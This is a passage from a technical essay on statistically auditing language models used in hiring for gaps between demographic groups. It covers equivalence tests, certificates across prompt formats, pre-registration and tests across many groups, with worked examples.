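The format effect cancels in scores, but it may not cancel in impact ratios. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below group A's. The employer interviews everyone above a cut-off:

| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
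| 1 standard deviation below A's average | 84.1% | 78.8% | 5.3 points | 0.94 |
| At A's average | 50.0% | 42.1% | 7.9 points | 0.84 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4 points | 0.73 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.9 points | 0.61 |

The gap in scores is the same in every row, but the impact ratio passes the four-fifths rule only in the first two. The number of people drops quickly far out in the tail of a bell curve, so a small shift in scores removes a large share of those above the cut-off.

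Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, which is one standard deviation above group A's average. If a new wording raises every score by one standard deviation, 70 becomes group A's average. The impact ratio then rises from 0.73 to 0.84, even though both groups' scores rose equally. An employer who always interviews the top 10% would see no change in the ratio, because the cut-off would rise with the scores.

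The auditor has to apply the employer's own selection rule and report the selection rates beside their ratio. The auditor should also report the score gap between groups, which shows whether a change in the ratio comes from the format affecting groups differently or only from the format raising scores for every group.

Barach found a similar problem with individual decisions. One way to look for biased decisions is to calculate how much of a person's score comes from protected characteristics and features closely linked to them. On census data, this measure did worse than chance at identifying the decisions that those characteristics had changed, with an AUC of 0.265. Barach attributes this to the measure ignoring how close each person was to the threshold. Even a large effect doesn't change the decision for someone far below the threshold, but a small one can for someone near it.

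### When finding no gap counts as evidence

Many audits test whether the gap is exactly zero. If the data are compatible with zero, the auditor reports no significant gap, and readers may take that as a pass. Huang and Hooker (2026) explain in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that this test fails because a small audit can miss a serious gap, while a large enough audit will detect any nonzero gap, however small.

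An auditor of a language model can exploit both problems, because invented applications cost very little. If a model selects 50% of one group and 49% of the other, about 19,200 applications per group are enough for an expected z value of 1.96. A gap of 0.1 percentage points requires about 1.9 million per group. An auditor can keep adding applications to find a significant gap, or stop early to avoid finding one.

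An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The auditor sets a limit in advance, assumes the gap is at least that large, and certifies the system only if the data contradict that assumption. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the auditor runs two one-sided tests, one for a gap of 10 points or more in favor of group A and one for the same gap in favor of group B. If each test uses the 5% level, the system passes exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −10 and 10 points. The interval is 90% because it leaves out 5% at each end.

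Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. A system passes if the whole interval is inside the limits and fails if the whole interval is outside them. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. With a limit of 10 points, four imaginary audits in a single format would come out like this:

| Applications per group | Selection rates | 90% interval for the gap | Test for zero gap | Equivalence test |
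|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 44% | −5.6 to 17.6 | Not significant | Insufficient information |
| 1,000 | 50% and 44% | 2.3 to 9.7 | Significant | Pass |
| 40,000 | 50% and 49% | 0.4 to 1.6 | Significant | Pass |
| 1,000 | 50% and 36% | 10.4 to 17.6 | Significant | Fail |

A careless reader would find the first audit reassuring, but it is the only inconclusive one. Auditors can no longer change the verdict at will by adding applications, because more data only narrow the interval around the true gap. Planted disparities show whether an analysis can detect a gap of a given size, but an equivalence test also shows how large a gap the data rule out.

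The auditor can work out the necessary number of applications in advance. For an 80% chance of passing, the number per group is roughly

n = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (limit − true gap)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, and the limit and gap are proportions. With one rate at 50% and a limit of 10 percentage points, the auditor needs about 860 applications per group if the true gap is 4 points and about 7,600 if it is 8. A developer whose model is close to the limit therefore has to pay for a much larger audit, which seems fair.

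The same test works for ratios. The system passes if the interval for the natural logarithm of the impact ratio lies between −0.223 and 0.223, which corresponds to ratios between 0.80 and 1.25.

Huang and Hooker used their method to test car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, and all 34 companies failed. The standard driver paid $34 to $158 more per year in mostly nonwhite zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk. Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration because the data describe zip codes, not individual customers.

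Their main technical point is that the usual standard errors are wrong for a pricing formula, because they assume random variation in the output and a formula always gives the same price for the same customer. In the Illinois data, the correct errors differed from the usual ones by a factor of up to 2.6, in both directions. Tests using the usual errors found no company that was using another factor as a stand-in for race, whereas tests using the correct errors found a statistically significant effect at all 34, large enough to flag at 16. A language model at temperature 0 behaves much like a pricing formula. Calling it again with the same application adds almost no information, so the auditor should count applications, not calls.

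An equivalence test protects applicants by making it unlikely that a model with too large a gap is certified. A regulator who wants to fine a company needs to avoid the opposite error of fining one whose gap is within the limit. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) offers a test for this purpose that assumes the gap is within the limit and declares a violation only when the data contradict this. The test also gives a lower bound on the gap, which would be about 10.4 points for the last audit in the table. The 100-application audit would justify neither a certificate nor a fine. The paper also proposes a more sensitive test for early warnings, which misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms when the gap is near the limit.

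Both parties have to decide in advance how much data to collect. If an auditor checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as the system passes, the system gets many chances to pass by luck. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tests against a tolerance, for use by auditors who collect data in stages with a limited number of queries.

Statistical methods cannot determine the limit. Vohra and Ravikiran based theirs on effects published in the charitable-aid study. On ratings, they could rule out an advantage for Black applicants of more than 0.084 points, just inside the limit of 0.090. This shows that the effect in hiring is smaller than the one in the aid study, but nobody has argued that a gap of 0.090 points is acceptable. A regulator would have to base the limit on the harm that a gap causes. The limit should also depend on the selection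 rate. When a model selects 50% of group A, a gap of 10 percentage points gives an impact ratio of 0.80, but when it selects 20%, the same gap gives 0.50.

### Ten formats and three certificates

An equivalence test in one format applies only to that format. To see what an auditor can conclude about several formats, suppose a model selects 50% of group A in each of ten formats, while group B's rate varies. The auditor sends 500 new applications for each group in each format.

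| Format | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B selected (%) | 47 | 49 | 44 | 50 | 38 | 46 | 51 | 43 | 48 | 44 |
| Gap (points) | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The mean gap is 4 points, and the limit is 10. Whether the system passes depends on what the auditor wants to certify:

| Certificate | What it covers | Result | Verdict |
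|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean gap over formats of this kind | 95% interval from 1.2 to 6.8 | Passes |
| Next-format | The true gap in one new format of this kind | 95% range from −1.8 to 9.8 | Barely passes |
| Every-format | The gap in each of the ten tested formats | Largest measured gap is 12 | Fails |

For the *average certificate*, the auditor treats each format's gap as one observation. The standard deviation of the ten gaps is 3.9 points, so the standard error of the mean is 3.9/√10, or 1.23. With ten observations, the interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the mean, which gives 4 ± 2.8 points.

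An auditor who pooled all 5,000 applications per group and ignored the formats would get a narrower interval, from 2.0 to 6.0. That interval is correct for the average of these ten formats but too narrow for other formats like them. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions in a test of ability from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has a wider interval. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

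The *next-format certificate* concerns an employer whose prompt the auditor has not seen. Some of the variation among the ten gaps is only sampling error. With 500 applications per group, this error has a variance of about 9.9, and the ten gaps have a variance of 15.1. The remaining 5.2 is the auditor's estimate of how much the true gap varies between formats, a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The range for a new format is

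mean gap ± t × √(variance between formats + standard error²)

which here is 4 ± 2.26 × √(5.2 + 1.5), or −1.8 to 9.8. Medical researchers call this a prediction interval and use it to predict the effect of a treatment in a new study.

This pass is fragile. The version of the formula usually used in medicine takes t from a distribution with one fewer degree of freedom, which gives an interval of −1.96 to 9.96. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this adjustment ad hoc. The estimate of the variation between formats is also very rough. If the true gap were the same in all formats, the measured gaps would still vary at least this much about 13% of the time. The data are equally compatible with a true standard deviation of 6.4 points. About 0.4% of formats have a gap above 10 points if the standard deviation is 2.3, and about 17% do if it is 6.4.

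Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness by simulation in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. A 95% range contains the true effect of a new study 95% of the time only on average over many analyses. When an analysis includes few studies, most ranges cover nearly all new effects but some cover far fewer, and the researcher cannot tell which kind they have. The auditor should therefore not write that 95% of formats have a gap below 9.8 points.

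The range is also for the true gap, not for the gap the next auditor will measure. Another audit with 500 applications per group in a new format could easily find a gap anywhere from −5.2 to 13.2 points, so a customer who measured a gap of 12 points would not have shown that the certificate was wrong.

The *every-format certificate* fails because of format 5, which has the largest of the ten measured gaps. The largest gap is usually an overestimate, because luck probably accounts for part of its size. *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (van Aert, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) explains how to correct a single study's result by moving it towards the average of all the studies. Here, about a third of the observed variance reflects real differences between formats, so the best estimate for format 5 is 4 + 0.34 × (12 − 4), or 6.7 points, well below the limit.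 The failure means that the auditor has not shown format 5 to be acceptable, and the obvious next step is to test it with more applications.

A strict version of this certificate would require each format to pass its own equivalence test. Even a model whose true gap was 4 points in every format would pass all ten tests in fewer than 1% of audits with 500 applications per group, and in about 85% with 2,000. An audit that uses this stricter standard therefore needs enough applications, or it will reject nearly every model with a moderate gap.

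### Which certificate fits which system

When an employer runs every application through one prompt, that prompt is part of the practice, and US law calls for claimants to identify the particular practice that harmed them. The employer's applicants are affected only by the gap in that format. An average gap of 4 points is therefore no defense for an employer that uses format 5, and a possible problem in format 5 is irrelevant if the employer uses format 9. A fixed deployment needs an every-format certificate that lists only the prompts in use. Often there is just one, so the auditor can use the whole budget to test it.

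The employer may want to choose its prompt from the ten after seeing the results. Choosing the fairest format before any real applications arrive seems sensible, subject to the legal doubts about race-conscious choices, but the auditor then has to test the chosen format again with new applications. Format 4 looks fairest, with no gap, but this result is probably lucky for the same reason that format 5's is unlucky. After the same correction, the best estimate is a 2.6-point gap in favor of group A.

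Someone will eventually edit the prompt, and strictly, each edit voids the certificate. This may discourage an employer from fixing even a spelling mistake. A reasonable compromise is to test the original prompt on many applications and a sample of slightly edited versions on fewer, then certify a next-format range for edits of that kind. Replacing ratings with rankings or changing the model would still require a new audit.

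The developer of a general-purpose model can't list the formats, because its customers have not written them yet. A new customer would learn little from an every-format certificate that covers ten formats. The average certificate covers a broader set of formats, but opposite gaps can cancel out. A model that favored group A by 15 points in half of all formats, and group B by 15 points in the other half, would have an average gap of zero yet exceed the limit for every customer. The next-format certificate is the best fit, because each new customer in effect brings the next format.

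Reporting the average makes sense when the goal is to estimate how many people a model harms in total. A regulator who wants to know how many more interviews group B would get from an even-handed model needs the mean gap, with each format weighted by the number of applicants it affects. That figure helps set priorities between models, but an individual employer cannot use it to judge whether its own use of the model is safe.

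The developer's certificate cannot replace the employer's, because a customer can't tell from a next-format range of −1.8 to 9.8 points whether its own gap is 0 or 9. Customers can use the developer's certificate to choose a model, but they then need to test the prompt they have written.

### Choosing the formats

A next-format range applies only to formats like those in the test. If the auditor writes ten polite variations of one sentence, the result covers only polite variations of that sentence. Drawing the formats at random from prompts that people use is better. An employer can supply its own prompts, and a developer can sample from its customers' prompts if their contracts permit it. An outside auditor without such access could collect prompts from a sample of employers and from software vendors' templates.

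*How many prompts, models, and runs?* warns that near-identical wordings make an instrument look more stable than it is, and that wordings that add or remove a criterion make it look less stable because they measure something else. It recommends using six to ten wordings, since fewer give little information about the variation between them, and having two experts confirm before data collection that the wordings are equivalent. With four prompts in its simulated data, the estimated variance between prompts was 0.053, but the interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996.

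Real prompts will not all be equivalent. Some employers ask for a score, others for a ranking, and some forbid ties. In the Sydney résumé experiment, prompts that allowed ties gave very different gaps from prompts that forbade them. A single range calculated from both kinds would describe neither, because the formula assumes that gaps follow a single bell curve. The auditor should first divide the prompt formats into types, then calculate a separate range for each.

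Within one type, more formats are usually a better investment than more applications per format. If the true gap varies between formats with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as in the example, 5,000 applications per group give these errors:

| Design | Standard error of the mean gap |
|---|---|
| 1 format with 5,000 applications per group | 2.5 points |
| 10 formats with 500 each | 1.2 points |
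| 50 formats with 100 each | 1.0 points |

An auditor who used a single format would report a standard error of only 1.0, because data from one format don't include the variation between formats.

These figures assume that the auditor uses new applications for each format. If the auditor reuses the same 500, their peculiarities affect all ten gaps in the same way and don't average out, so the analysis has to include the applications as a separate source of error. Messing does this with a *mixed model*, a regression that estimates how much of the variation comes from the items (here, the applications), the wording, the judge and their combinations. Messing treats items and wordings as random draws from a larger population, and the AI model and the temperature as fixed choices. That suits an audit because the certificate should cover new applications and wordings but not other AI models.

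Messing advises starting with a small pilot study that varies the same factors that vary in real use, then spending the budget on the factors that cause the most variation. In a safety benchmark, using three wordings and three judges reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the original design. Using five wordings and repeating every call eight times reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

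Auditors can also test many formats without running every application in each. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimated how models would score on a knowledge test under each of 100 prompt templates, while running only about as many questions as it takes to test two templates in full. Their method randomly assigns questions to templates so that every template and every question is used about equally often. It then fits a statistical model from educational testing. In the simplest form of that model, the probability of a correct answer depends on how easy the template makes the test minus how difficult the question is. The method uses the fitted model to estimate the results for combinations of template and question that were not tested.

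Maia Polo and colleagues studied accuracy, so an auditor would have to adapt their method to measure gaps between groups. Its simplest form assumes that a template helps or hinders all questions equally. In an audit of job applications, that assumption would rule out in advance the possibility that a template affects one group more than another. Fitting the statistical model to each group separately avoids this problem. The auditor could then report the distribution of gaps across templates, including the gap that only 5% of templates exceed. This figure would suit a general-purpose model well and does not require the gaps to follow a bell curve. The method does not specify which templates to include.

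### Fixing the choices in advance

Testing many formats gives a developer or auditor more results to choose from. In the example, someone who ran all ten formats and published only the result most favorable to group B would report that group B does 1 point better than group A. Messing calculates the expected benefit of this choice by multiplying the expected maximum of K random draws by the standard deviation of the results. For ten draws from a bell curve, the expected maximum is 1.54, and multiplying it by the example's standard deviation of 3.9 gives about 6 points. A system with an average gap of 10 points would typically appear to have a gap of 4.

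*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how a developer can choose the groups to compare or the measure of fairness, as well as the prompt format, to get a favorable result. Messing cites a study of models that label texts for researchers. In that study, someone who chose the model and prompt maliciously could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

The remedy is to fix these choices before seeing any results. Huang and Hooker require the auditor to settle the fairness criterion, the groups, the limits, the method for standard errors and the sample in advance. For a language model, the auditor also needs to settle the prompt formats and the rule for drawing them, the type of certificate, and how to treat refusals and unreadable answers.

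Publishing the list of formats before the audit would let a developer tune the model to them. The auditor can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that anyone with the list can calculate but that nobody can turn back into the list. After the audit, the auditor releases the list, and outsiders can check that it produces the same code.

An auditor with a fixed plan can still follow up a surprising result. Vohra and Ravikiran ran five additional analyses after seeing their first results, labeled them as additional, and kept them separate from the 36 planned comparisons. In the ten-format example, an auditor could retest format 5 with 5,000 applications, as long as the report includes both the original result and the retest.

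Another approach is to report the results under every defensible choice, which *One Model Many Scores* (2023) calls a multiverse analysis. The paper calculates fairness for each combination of design and evaluation decisions in an example system that predicts who has public health insurance. Different evaluation decisions led to very different fairness scores for the same model. A multiverse analysis exposes selective reporting, but it produces hundreds of results and no verdict, so an auditor who has to issue a certificate still needs to state in advance which analysis will decide the outcome.

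### Testing many groups

Auditors rarely compare only two groups. New York's audits include 14 combinations of sex and race, which means 13 comparisons with a reference group. Whether these comparisons need a statistical correction depends on what the auditor claims.

An auditor who wants to accuse a system of exceeding the limit for some group needs to correct for multiple tests. If all 13 true gaps were exactly at the limit and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false accusation at the 5% level would be 49% (1 − 0.95¹³). Tang and colleagues combine their test for violations with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Their guarantee applies only to groups that do not overlap, so it would cover the 14 combinations but not a list that also includes women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole.

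An auditor who wants to certify that no group's gap exceeds the limit does not need to correct for multiple tests. The system must pass every test, so if any group's gap is too large, the system has at most a 5% chance of being certified. However, a fair system may often fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of 13 independent tests, it passes all of them only 25% of the time. Larger samples are the right way to raise that rate. Dropping the smallest groups would also raise it, but would leave out the people the auditor knows least about.

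The choice of reference group can also bias the comparison. An impact ratio compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, and the highest of 14 measured rates is likely to be high partly by chance. An auditor can choose the reference group in advance or use confidence bounds that hold for all groups at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) calculates such bounds with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers a faster method that needs no resampling and can certify groups as fair or flag them as unfair.

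Methods of this kind do not automatically account for prompt formats. The one by Tang and colleagues, for example, assumes that observations are independent, but 500 applications from one group under the same prompt all share that prompt's effect on the group. An auditor who used it on all 10,000 applications from the ten-format example would get bounds too narrow for an eleventh format. The auditor could instead treat each format's gap as a single observation, as in the average certificate, or resample whole formats rather than individual applications. Both approaches need more than a handful of formats.

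The verdict for some groups will remain "insufficient information". An auditor can write more applications for a small group, but an employer's records may contain only a few dozen from that group. If nine of the 14 groups pass and there is too little data to judge the other five, the certificate should name all five, because readers are likely to assume that any unnamed group passed.
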